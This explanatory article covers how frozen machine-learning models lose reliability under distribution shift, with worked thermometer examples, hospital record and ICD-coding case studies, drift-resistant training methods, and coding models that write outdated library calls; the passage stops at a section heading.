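# How deployed AI models become less reliable as the world around them changes

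## What can change around a model whose parameters stay fixed

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters by fitting the function to examples, and most models then go into service with their parameters fixed. A fixed model gives the same output for the same input (or, for a language model, the same odds of each output) on its first day and five years later. Meanwhile, hospitals replace their record software, programmers rename library functions, web designers move buttons, people coin new words, and malware authors rewrite code that detectors have learned to catch. The model's answers can then get worse even though the model itself has not changed. Engineers call this model drift, decay or ageing. Researchers use the broader term distribution shift for any difference between a model's training data and the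 data it receives in use.

### The three parts that can move

Call the frozen model $f$. For any one case, say a patient, let $X$ be the patient's true state, $X^*$ what the hospital records of it, and $Y$ the correct answer. The model's expected error at time $t$ is

$$R_t(f) = E_t[\mathrm{loss}(f(X^*), Y)]$$

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the average runs over the cases that arrive at time $t$. The $f$ carries no subscript, because it is the same function throughout. If $R_t(f)$ moves, the cases, the records or the correct answers must have moved. Provided the record depends only on the patient's true state, the joint distribution splits into three factors:

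$$P_t(X, X^*, Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)\,P_t(X^* \mid X)$$

A change in the first factor, $P(X)$, is population shift, where the mix of patients changes. Its usual technical name is covariate shift, at least when $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, and practitioners often call it data drift. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is concept change, usually called concept drift, where the correct answer for the same patient changes. The third factor, $P(X^* \mid X)$, describes how the hospital turns a patient into a record. A change in this factor is recording shift, though it has no settled name. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) treats something close to it as "domain shift", and Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, call it a change in how the data pipeline "materializes" its features. They list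 faults such as fields that go missing, lookups between two tables that fail, activity summaries that arrive a week old, and codes that change meaning. Adversarial shift occurs when an adversary deliberately changes any of the three factors.

The model receives only the recorded input $X^*$, so a recording fault can look like a change in the world, and live data alone are often not enough to tell which has happened.

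### A thermometer that changes units

In an invented example, a rule flags a patient as possibly infected when the thermometer reads above 38.0 °C. The rule's only parameter is the number 38.0. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the infection. The rule misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, so its error rate is 0.065.

Then the hospital buys thermometers that report Fahrenheit. A healthy temperature of 36.8 °C is now recorded as 98.2, and every reading on the ward is well above the rule's threshold of 38.0. The rule flags all 1,000 patients, so it catches all 100 infections, but its 900 false alarms raise the error from 0.065 to 0.9. A monitor that counted only missed infections would show an improvement. The patients and their infections are the same as before, and only the recording process has changed. Subtracting 32 from each reading and multiplying by 5/9 converts it back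 to Celsius. With the converted readings, the old rule flags the same 125 patients as before, and the error returns to 0.065.

The patients themselves can also change. A bad winter doubles the number above 38.0 °C from 125 to 250, while the likelihood of infection on either side of that line stays the same. The rule now raises 90 false alarms and misses about 17 infections, and its error rises to about 0.107. It is as accurate as before on each side of the line, but more patients are now above it, where the rule is wrong more often. The records are correct, so there is nothing to convert.

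### When translation is enough, and when it fails

The Fahrenheit case generalises. Suppose a record that used to read $x$ now reads $g(x)$, and suppose some function $h$ satisfies $h(g(x)) = x$ for every record that occurs. Then

$$f(h(g(x))) = f(x)$$

and the old model, placed behind $h$, gives every case the answer it would have given before the change. Its error is the old error, with no parameter altered and no new labelled data. Software that sits between the world and the model and applies $h$ is a compatibility layer. The guarantee covers recording shift only. If the bad winter and the new thermometers arrive together, the conversion still works, and leaves the hospital with the error that the winter alone would have caused.

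Writing $h$ requires knowing $g$. For images this is often impossible, because nobody has a formula that turns one scanner's pictures into another's. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to learn the correction instead. At training time, the method saves a histogram of each internal feature of the network. In deployment, it adjusts the layers that extract features until the histograms on new, unlabelled images match the saved ones, and it leaves the final classifier unchanged. This is halfway between translation and retraining, because some parameters do change. The method also assumes that the histograms shifted because the measurements changed, not because the patients did. In the thermometer example, if the patients really are hotter this month, forcing the new histogram to match the old one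 erases a real fever.

Leest and colleagues tested a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They introduced five recording faults into twelve weeks of real data, including a change in monetary units, which is similar to the Fahrenheit mistake. In week 9, correcting the units gave by far the largest measured gain of any repair. In week 6, a failed join had wiped out profile data for a substantial share of users, yet repairing it gained little, so the size of a recording change is a poor guide to the harm it does.

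Translation fails when the new record lacks information the model uses. Suppose the hospital stops storing temperatures and records only whether each patient has a fever, with the cutoff at 37.5 °C. Of the 1,000 patients, 300 are recorded as having a fever, and 90 of those are infected. Any $h$ must assign all 300 the same temperature, so the rule flags either all of them, making 220 mistakes, or none, making 100. Both are worse than 65. With the cutoff at 38.0 °C, this rule would still work because it uses only which side of that cutoff a temperature falls on, but a model that distinguished 38.5 from 40 would not. Information can also be lost less visibly, when a record omits its unit. A program can tell Celsius from Fahrenheit in human temperatures because the ranges don't overlap, but a body weight of 80 could be in kilograms or pounds.

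The correct answer may change instead. Suppose a new infection spreads that rarely causes fever, and only 30 of the 100 infected patients now exceed 38.0 °C. The rule misses the other 70 and still raises 45 false alarms, for an error of 0.115. The thermometers are accurate and the units are right, but a reading of 37.0 °C no longer means "almost certainly not infected". Eastwood and colleagues point to a similar case in a standard image benchmark, where "desk chair" covers quite different objects in the two collections a model has to adapt between, so restoring the old features restores the wrong concept.

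An adversary can break the condition in another way. Suppose the rule is used at a border post, where a traveller with a fever wants to avoid quarantine, and the compatibility layer converts any reading labelled F. The traveller labels 39.5 °C as Fahrenheit, the layer converts it to 4.2 °C, and the rule raises no alarm. If an engineer then rejects impossible temperatures, the traveller can take paracetamol, which changes $X$ itself. The condition $h(g(x)) = x$ assumes that $g$ stays fixed while someone writes $h$, but here the traveller chooses $g$ after learning what $h$ does.

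### Other remedies, and a measure that can mislead

A supplier can deal with recording shift through versioning. The thermometer maker labels each release and keeps the old ones available, so hospitals can still get the Celsius output as version 1. A hospital can then pin version 1, which means requesting it by name and staying on it until the hospital decides to move. The hospital needs no translation as long as the maker keeps version 1 running. Versioning and pinning don't help with the fever-free infection, because it isn't a supplier's release that a hospital can decline.

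Retraining changes the parameters by training on newer data, either from scratch or starting from the old values. Given enough Fahrenheit readings with known outcomes, it would move the threshold to about 100.4 and restore the old error rate, though with more work than translating the readings. It can also handle some concept changes that translation cannot, if the records contain another sign of the new infection. Retraining requires recent correct answers and some way of knowing when to retrain. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that a static fraud-detection model's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the static one, but each of them also declined.

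Whether a loss of reliability is visible depends on the measure. AUROC, a common one, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. If a ward's thermometers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a fixed Celsius fever threshold will flag every patient, but the AUROC of the readings will stay the same because the patients' order by temperature has not changed. The hospital admission model in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* showed a similar pattern. It learned from 2016 and 2017 data, and in a simulated run over the following six years its mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 of the training period. But its average daily bed error went from 0.04 to 7.42, a change that someone monitoring only AUROC would have missed.

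Other measures exaggerate decay. For the model in *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, precision-recall AUC, which depends on how common positive cases are, fell from 0.881 in the first month to 0.777 over twelve months. Part of that drop came from denials becoming rarer. Over the same windows, the share of denied claims fell from 0.448 to 0.330, while AUROC fell by only 0.035.

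### How common decay is

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to count how often models degrade over time, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They fitted four standard kinds of model (a penalized linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) to each of 32 datasets. To imitate deployment, they trained each model on one year of data ending at a random date, tested it a random number of days later, and divided its squared error by its squared error at training time. They found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

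That number is of historical interest, but it is not an estimate of how many deployed systems fail. Fifteen of the 32 datasets covered flight delays at US airports, eleven covered share prices, four came from outpatient clinics in one hospital, and two recorded temperature and humidity in Basel. They are not a sample of deployed systems, and four models fitted to data from the same airport are hardly four independent observations. Vela and colleagues also kept only datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict, because they wanted to know whether models decay when the data look calm. That choice suited their question, but it excludes the sudden breaks that cause much of the damage in practice. The article does not state how large a rise in error had to be to count as degradation, and a degraded model may still be good enough to use.

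Another result from the same study holds up better. On one dataset, the linear regression stayed accurate for years, while the neural network did well for one year and then deteriorated sharply. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone cannot explain ageing. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the expected error of a fixed function can change only if the joint distribution of records and answers changes. But the comparison does show that the same drift can make one fitted function much less accurate while barely affecting another.

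*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026) compared how much different architectures decay over time. It used three datasets: 37,921 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, classified by the sitter's sex; 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, used to predict star ratings; and the titles and abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025, sorted into seven subjects. For each period, Holzinger and Colletti trained a model on all the data up to and including that period, then tested it on every period, earlier and later. They measured decay as the average score on the last training period minus the average score on all later periods.

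On the portraits, convolutional networks, which build their features from small patches of the image, started with the highest accuracy and lost the most. The largest fell 13.7 points, from about 93% to 79.0%, while a small network with no built-in notion of image structure lost only 7.1 points, from about 69% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti infer that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust afterwards. The portraits support this as a claim about rates of decay, but users care about the accuracy that remains, and the convolutional network was still almost 17 points ahead. Similarly, on the reviews, the most stable model, a frozen pretrained language encoder, ended with a higher error (0.849) than the recurrent network that decayed most (0.824). The ranking of model families did reverse for models whose training stopped in early 2014, with later errors averaging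 1.101 for recurrent networks and 0.993 for simple networks that ignore word order. On the preprints, most models lost a similar 2.5 to 3.7 points, whatever their design. Model size complicates all these comparisons, because on the portraits the smallest version of each of three network types decayed less than the larger versions.

A frozen model can also score higher on later data. Convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost 16.7 points on later years, while those trained on portraits up to 1978 gained 5.3. A frozen network does not improve with age, so the portraits after 1978 must have been easier for it. Later data can also be harder, even for newly trained models. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) shows this on the same collection. Around 1970, one of its models scored 99% on its own period and 77% on the years after it. That later accuracy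 was about 90% of what models trained on those later years achieved, so the newer models scored only about 86% themselves. The loss that retraining could recover is the gap between $R_t(f)$ and the error of a model trained at time $t$, which is often much smaller than the fall in the raw score.

Evidence from working systems is thinner and shows no single rate of decline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models that predict deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) followed forecasts of processor and memory use across 16 time series and did not find gradual decay in all of them. In some, error jumped suddenly, and in at least one it later came back down. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed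 four clinical systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, with parameters and decision thresholds unchanged, and found that none performed as well as it had in validation. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, often worsened before the ranking of patients did. The losses were more closely associated with changes in which data reached the model, and how late, than with changes in the patients.

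## Hospital prediction models after new record software and new diagnosis codes

In 2008, the intensive care units at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced their record software, which abruptly changed how patient data was stored. The old system, Philips CareVue, stored heart rate in field 211. The new one, MetaVision, stored it in field 220045, and the other bedside measurements moved to new fields as well. This was almost entirely a recording shift, because the staff were still measuring the same things.

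Many researchers have trained prediction models on this hospital's records because a public database, MIMIC-III, contains its intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. To protect patients, the database's curators shift each patient's dates by a random offset into the years between 2100 and 2200. Users of the public version therefore cannot train on early years and test on later ones. They shuffle all the stays together instead, so the training and test sets each contain records from both software systems, and researchers can't see the effect of the change in their test results. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real years under a special agreement and tested models on later years than they were trained on.

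### The Boston experiment

Nestor and colleagues selected 21,877 intensive care stays that were the patient's first and lasted at least 36 hours. They built an hourly table of 181 laboratory results and vital signs for the first 24 hours of each stay, and added seven demographic features. More than 90% of the hourly measurements were missing because patients don't get every test every hour. The models used these data to predict whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would last longer than three days (47.1% did).

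The researchers compared four types of model: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), and two neural networks that process the hours in sequence, an LSTM and a GRU-D. The GRU-D has a built-in way to handle missing data. Each model received the measurements in one of four forms. The first kept all 181 raw fields separate. The second used principal component analysis, a statistical compression method, to reduce them to 68 combinations. The third used an automatic method to group fields with similar names. For the fourth, the researchers grouped the fields by hand into 68 clinical concepts, such as "heart rate" or "white blood cell count".

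The researchers also used three training regimes. In the first, they trained the model on stays from 2001 and 2002 and never updated it. In the second, they retrained it every year on only the previous year's stays, and in the third, they retrained it every year on all previous stays. The table gives the results for predicting death under the third regime, which supplies the most data. The largest fall is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the AUROC in the worst later year.

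| Model | Average AUROC, raw fields | Average AUROC, 68 concepts | Largest fall, raw fields | Largest fall, 68 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A fall of 0.29 is most of the difference between a good model and random guessing, and it occurred even though the researchers retrained the model every year on all available data. With the same patients and the same kind of model, grouping the fields cut the fall to 0.06. Grouping helped the LSTM less, and it still lost 0.13. Predictions of long stays declined less even without grouping. The forest lost 0.10 with raw fields and 0.03 with grouped fields, and the GRU-D lost only 0.01 even with raw fields.

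Some of the increase in the concept column's averages comes from grouping, which fills gaps and pools measurements of the same thing, rather than from resistance to the software change. When Nestor and colleagues shuffled the years in the usual way, the AUROC of logistic regression still rose from 0.71 with raw fields to 0.85 with concepts. The falls are therefore better evidence of stability than the averages. The shuffled test also gave the raw random forest an AUROC of 0.82, while its true yearly average was 0.76 with wide swings. A hospital that relied on the usual test would have expected a better and much steadier model than it got.

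### Why yearly retraining lagged

Suppose the hospital retrains its model at the end of 2007, before MetaVision starts up. The training table can include a column for field 220045, but it will be empty. A decision tree cannot split patients on an empty column, and a regression has no basis for giving it a weight. Once MetaVision is running, new patients' heart rates are recorded in column 220045 instead of column 211, so the model processes their data as if nobody had taken their pulse. The same happens with blood pressure, temperature and the other measurements whose fields changed.

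Retraining a year later helps only a little, because what the model learned about field 211 does not carry over to field 220045. It has to relearn from new stays with known outcomes that a racing heart is a bad sign. The study averages only about 1,800 stays a year, with about 135 deaths, and the model has to use those same deaths to learn about all the new fields. Most of the models did not recover quickly, and the GRU-D began to recover only after about two years of MetaVision data.

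The scarcity of training data comes more from the field numbers than from medicine. With the 68 concepts, which keep a measurement such as heart rate in one column, models trained on a single year of deaths did almost as well on later patients as models trained on ten times as much data.

### An interface designed in advance

Nestor and colleagues made the concept mapping by hand and trained their models on the concepts from the start. They did not test adding a mapping to a model already trained on CareVue fields, so their results do not show that a hospital with a failing model should add a mapping instead of retraining.

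For heart rate, a compatibility layer that copied every value from 220045 into 211 would work just as well. White blood cell counts are harder because CareVue had three fields for them (861, 1127 and 1542) and MetaVision had one (220546). A model trained on raw fields may have learned something different about each of the three, depending on which patients tended to have values there, and a new record doesn't show which of the three would have applied. A model trained on concepts never learned the distinction because the mapping had always averaged the three together, which lost some detail but made the later translation exact.

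The researchers also had hindsight, since they drew up their groups years after the switch, using the field lists of both systems. A hospital in 2007 could have trained a model on "heart rate", but someone would still have had to add field 220045 to that group on the day MetaVision went live. This is a small job for a clinician with a list of fields, and it needs no data on deaths, whereas retraining on raw fields needed a couple of years of such data. However, the mapping was specific to this database, and Nestor and colleagues note that another record system would need a new one, made with clinical experts.

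Two other methods left the grouping to software. Compressing the fields into 68 combinations did worse than using the raw fields, as one might expect of a method that learns its combinations from years in which the new columns were empty. The automatic grouping looked up each field's name in a large medical dictionary, the Unified Medical Language System, and put fields with a common concept together. This helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D keep some of their performance across the change, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The automatic groups themselves seem to have been poor, since even on shuffled years logistic regression scored 0.68 with them and 0.85 with the manual groups.

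Language models have since made the names of medical events more useful for prediction. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a children's hospital in Toronto that takes in a written description of each event in a patient's record, such as a laboratory test or a diagnosis, whereas most such models use a fixed list of codes. A frozen text encoder turns each description into a list of numbers, so two names for the same test should get similar numbers. A separate part of the model handles measured values. The researchers tested the model on the same patients and outcomes after replacing the standardised event names with the hospital's own. Only two descriptions appeared in exactly the same form in both the standardised set of 19,686 and the hospital's set of 523,724. Across 74 prediction tasks, mean AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848, while a model trained from scratch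 on the hospital's own names reached 0.873.

Guo and colleagues describe this as recovering 97.1% of the reference model's AUROC. Measured from chance level, the figure is about 93%, which is still a good result when nearly every name had changed. The main network stayed frozen, but the researchers had to fit a small final classifier for each task, using patients with known outcomes who were described in the new names. A control version that gave every description a random list of numbers, so that similar names had nothing in common, still reached an AUROC of 0.780. The meaning of the names therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the AUROC, and the rest comes from the measured values, the timing of events and the refitted classifier.

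The same study moved a conventional model with a fixed vocabulary from Toronto to the Boston hospital, where it discarded 69% of events because its vocabulary had no entry for them. With a refitted classifier, its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.823 for the model that used descriptions. As with the failed join in the music-subscription data, losing these events did less harm than the percentage suggests.

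### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

American hospitals also record diagnoses as codes, which they use for billing and statistics. The codes come from an extended version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains. On 1 October 2015, after two postponements, the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, counted 14,567 permitted codes before the change and 71,486 in 2017. The switch was as sudden as the one in Boston, but it affected the whole country. In the insurance claims they studied, 99.8% of diagnoses already carried the new codes in October 2015.

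The standard tool for bridging the two systems is a crosswalk, a lookup table that lists the counterparts in one revision for each code in the other. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services published a widely used set called the General Equivalence Mappings. One old code may map to one new code or several, several old codes may map to one new code or several, and some codes have no counterpart. Only about 5% of ICD-9 codes have a one-to-one match, according to Ellis and colleagues. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of Illinois billing records in which 36% of the mappings were ambiguous or complex.

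One ICD-9 code, used in childbirth statistics for heart failure or cardiac arrest during surgery, has six counterparts in ICD-10. An engineer who wants to keep an old model running must translate new records into ICD-9, which is easy in this case because all six new codes map to the same old one. Training a new model on old records requires translating them into ICD-10, and the old records lack the detail needed to choose among the six codes. When several ICD-9 codes merge into one ICD-10 code, translating new records into ICD-9 is the harder direction. Many-to-many mappings cause trouble in both directions.

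Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a neural network on insurance claims up to the end of 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke in people with coronary artery disease. They then tested the model month by month without retraining it. Its AUROC fell gradually at first, then rapidly between October and December 2015, even though they had converted every ICD-9 code to ICD-10 with the official mappings and shortened all codes to their first three characters, which stand for broad categories.

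Performance fell despite the crosswalk, but flaws in the crosswalk may not be the only cause. A patient for whom the model made a prediction in October 2015 had a medical history coded almost entirely in ICD-9. Any diagnosis that counted the patient as a heart failure case came at least three months later and was coded in ICD-10. The drop could be due as much to a change in who counted as a case as to the codes that went into the model.

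Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by giving more weight to earlier patients' records that resembled the first three months of ICD-10 data, and by training networks to represent patients from the two periods similarly. This improved one network slightly, but its predictions remained weak. Its accuracy rose from 53.0% to 53.2% for heart failure a year ahead, and from 62.5% to 63.4% at 90 days. Guessing would score 50%, because they had matched every case with one control.

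### When the counts jump

Most users of diagnosis codes rely on software called a grouper, which sorts the 70,000 codes into a few hundred categories, much as the Boston researchers sorted fields into concepts. Ellis and colleagues tested whether three groupers gave steady results across the switch to the new codes, using monthly claims from 2010 to 2017 for more than 18 million privately insured people. The age and sex of the insured population barely changed at the switch, so a sudden jump in the recorded rate of a disease would probably come from the change in coding.

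In two of the three systems, about 16% of categories rose or fell by at least 20% at the switch. Recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% in the system that the federal government used to distribute money among health insurers, but did not change meaningfully when another federal agency's system was applied to the same claims. The results differed because the insurers' system began including one common type of heart attack in its heart attack category in 2015, while the other system had always included it.

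Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% in the insurers' system, although the patients were no sicker. Under ICD-9, a doctor would often enter diabetes and low blood sugar as two codes, which the software did not necessarily connect. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, and the grouper puts it in the category for complications. A frozen model that had learned to associate this category with serious illness would now raise its estimates for many people whose condition had not changed.

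The third system, the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters, showed no large jumps, though 11 of the chapters had small detectable breaks. A chapter such as "diseases of the circulatory system" is stable because most changes happen within it, but its breadth also limits its use for telling a mild condition from a deadly one. The 68 bedside concepts mostly avoided this trade-off between stability and detail, because a heart rate is the same quantity in both record systems, while a diagnosis code also reflects rules about what to write down, which ICD-10 changed.

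Labels built from diagnosis codes shift in the same way. In *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US*, Hirai, Owens and colleagues (2022) tracked life-threatening complications in almost six million hospital deliveries from 2012 to 2019. They checked their code lists by translating from the old revision to the new one and back, but recorded heart failure or arrest during surgery still fell from 0.8 per 10,000 deliveries in 2015 to 0.1 in 2016, although the new list had six codes for it and the old list had one. Recorded disseminated intravascular coagulation, a dangerous clotting disorder, fell from 28.2 to 19.8. Recorded eclampsia (seizures in pregnancy) rose from 6.6 to 10.4, then fell to 6.9 by 2019. Deaths in hospital, which do not depend on diagnosis codes, showed no significant break at the switch.

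A frozen model whose predicted risks for the clotting disorder had been well calibrated would appear to overstate the danger by about 40% in 2016, and a monitor that compared predictions with recorded outcomes would raise an alarm. Retraining would stop the alarm by fitting the model to the new coding habits. That would be an improvement only if the new codes were closer than the old ones to what happened to the women, which can't be determined from the codes alone. The overall rate of severe complications, which combined 20 measures, did not shift significantly at the switch, so a broader label would have been safer here.

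The change to new codes disrupted some diagnosis counts more than others. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study of a million patients in the veterans' health system that found diagnoses of 34 chronic conditions largely consistent across the change, with exceptions such as Alzheimer's disease and arthritis. Another study, of older adults with serious illness, found no significant differences. Where counts did jump, researchers had generally not established whether the cause was the mapping, coding mistakes or the new codes themselves.

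### Later records from the same hospital

More recent work uses MIMIC-IV, a successor database with records from 2008 onward. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 hospital admissions up to 2019 to train models that predict death in hospital, with a separate set for each of the 12 years. They then tested each year's models on all the other years. The inputs were demographic details and each admission's diagnoses and procedures, grouped into chapters common to ICD-9 and ICD-10.

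Models did best on years with the same coding system as their training data, whether those years came before or after the training year. The researchers also compared the yearly data distributions without using a model and found the same two periods, so a hospital might get a warning before it has outcomes to check. They support the link between these distributions and model performance with a statistical test that treats the 12 years as independent, which overstates the evidence because neighbouring years resemble each other anyway. The public data date each admission only to within about a year, so the break appears around 2014. Repeating the analysis with the database's own three-year groups gave the same main conclusions.

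The researchers call part of the change a concept shift, because the link between some chapters and death changed along with the chapters' frequencies. In terms of the earlier formula, another possible explanation is that ICD-10 puts different patients in a chapter, which changes the chapter's death rate even when each patient's own risk stays the same. In that case, $P(Y \mid X^*)$, the link between the record and the outcome, changed, while $P(Y \mid X)$ may not have. The overall death rate was stable throughout. If this second explanation is right, better grouping could repair the damage.

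Models that leave out diagnosis codes have maintained their performance far better over time on the same hospital's records. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, used age, sex, and 42 vital signs and laboratory tests to predict death among patients still in intensive care after 48 hours. They trained on stays from 2008 to 2016. Their main model's AUROC was 0.878 on other stays from that period, 0.900 on stays from 2017 to 2019, and 0.896 on stays from 2020 to 2022, which overlapped the pandemic and had longer stays and more deaths. They excluded diagnosis codes because hospitals typically assign them at discharge, too late for a prediction during the stay. The same objection applies to the 2025 study's models, which help show how the data changed but could not have warned a doctor in time.

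*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a similar result over a longer gap. A model trained on the older database, MIMIC-III, had an AUROC of 0.861 on that database and, without retraining, 0.864 on patients from 2014 to 2019. Of its 135 input variables, 132 had counterparts in the newer database, and the other three stayed empty.

Both results suggest that population shift is a minor threat to predicting deaths in intensive care when the inputs keep their meaning. They don't show that intensive care stayed the same for a decade, since both come from one hospital and researchers had already matched the variables across periods. Performance transferred less well to other hospitals than to later years. When Uddin and colleagues applied their model to 205 other American hospitals, its AUROC was 0.809, even after they had mapped the variables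 by hand and converted one blood test that some hospitals reported per decilitre and others per litre. The AUROC of plain logistic regression was only about 0.01 below their model's in the later Boston years, but 0.08 below it at the other hospitals.

### Models built to age slowly

Researchers who expect the record to change, but don't know how, might try to train a model that depends less on whatever is likely to change. The Toronto group behind the description-based model had tested five such methods some years earlier (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*). A network trained on data from 2008 to 2010 and not updated lost up to 0.090 AUROC by 2017 to 2019. The largest loss was in predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, it meant missing one more of the 11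 who would develop sepsis. The five methods either were designed to find patterns that held in every period or gave extra weight to the period with the most errors. None was reliably better than ordinary training on all the data up to 2016, while training on data from the final period gained up to 0.071 more.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, take a different route with a method they call ADAPT. They fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and one to the current year. Each regression is a list of weights, so they can mix several years' models by averaging their weights in different proportions. They discard mixtures that predict badly on current patients they have held back. The remaining set, $C$, stands for futures that seem plausible. In outline, ADAPT then picks the weights

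$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\, \max_{b \in C}\, L(\beta, b)$$

where $L(\beta, b)$ is the error of a model with weights $\beta$ if patients' outcomes come to follow mixture $b$. The chosen model is the one whose worst case within the set is least bad. The calculation needs only the weights from past years and no old patient records, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to them.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on mental health patients in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, with records from 2005 to 2021. The task was to predict a suicide attempt within a year. They measured ageing as the share of a fresh model's advantage over chance that an older model has lost:

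$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fresh}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{old}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{fresh}} - 0.5}$$

If a fresh model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the loss is 10%. After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% on average and a regression trained on all past data had lost 5.1%. After eight years, they had lost 7.7% and 12.1%, and a regression trained on a single year had lost more than 17%. A more cautious method, which guards against every mixture and discards none, lost only 5.2% in eight years but was much weaker from the start. ADAPT was also the most accurate when new, with a mean AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.800 for the regression trained on all past data.

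The coding switch had only a small effect. On patients from 2020, the version trained for 2016 scored 0.869 and the one trained for 2015 scored 0.863. The effect was small partly because all the methods compared used diagnoses that a grouper had already combined across ICD-9 and ICD-10. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but it does not show how well ADAPT would work with ungrouped codes. The outcome was a suicide attempt as recorded in the codes, so part of the measured decline could again come from changes in the labels.

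ADAPT uses old data to resist ageing, and *Bridging the Version Gap* (2026) gives some reason to keep old records even after their coding system is retired. It describes a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. Adding ICD-9 records to the ICD-10 training data raised the model's F1 score on rare ICD-10 codes from 8.4 to 10.7 out of 100. Both scores are low, but old records may be among the few examples a hospital has of a rare disease.

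Xiong and colleagues find repeated retraining impractical in hospitals because of the cost of expert labelling, the computing required and the regulatory hurdles, so a model that lasts longer between updates would be useful. Their method assumes the future will resemble some mixture of past years, and they say an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures. A new coding system can break the same assumption. ICD-11 has nearly 55,000 codes, against about 14,400 in the World Health Organization's version of ICD-10. Models from earlier years have no weights for codes that did not yet exist, and mixing the models does not add them, so someone would first have to map the new codes to the old groups.

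## Coding models and the libraries that change after training

Most programs rely on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other programmers maintain. A program calls a function by writing its name and the values it should work on, called arguments. Maintainers regularly publish new releases, some of which rename a function, remove it or change the arguments it accepts. The Boston hospital's old record software went out of use when it was replaced, but old releases of a library stay in use for years because each project's programmers choose when to upgrade. A language model that writes code therefore serves some projects that need the old call and others that need the new one, with a single set of parameters.

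### Code from many releases at once

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next piece of text in a vast number of existing files, so it learns which calls tend to follow which code. Programmers wrote those files over many years, for many releases of the libraries they used. If they recorded which releases their code needed, they usually did so in a separate file. A call that was standard for ten years appears in far more files than its recent replacement, so the model is more likely to write the old one.

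Older releases of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, let a programmer count how many values fall into each of several intervals like this:

```python
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3])
```

SciPy's maintainers later removed the function and told users to call NumPy, a related library, directly:

```python
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram([1, 2, 2, 3])
```

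The first program stops with an error under a new release of SciPy. The second works with whichever release the project has, so a model that always wrote the second would avoid this error.

Many changes offer no such safe choice. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who uses release 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn and wants a chart with its smoothing bandwidth scaled to 1.5. The model GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, as earlier releases required. Release 0.13.0 replaced `bw` with two arguments, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, which the function in earlier releases does not have.

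This is concept change for a project that has just moved to the new release, because the same request now has a different correct answer, but nothing has changed for a project that stays on the old one. A model that had learned both releases well could serve both projects if each request named the release.

### How often the calls are wrong

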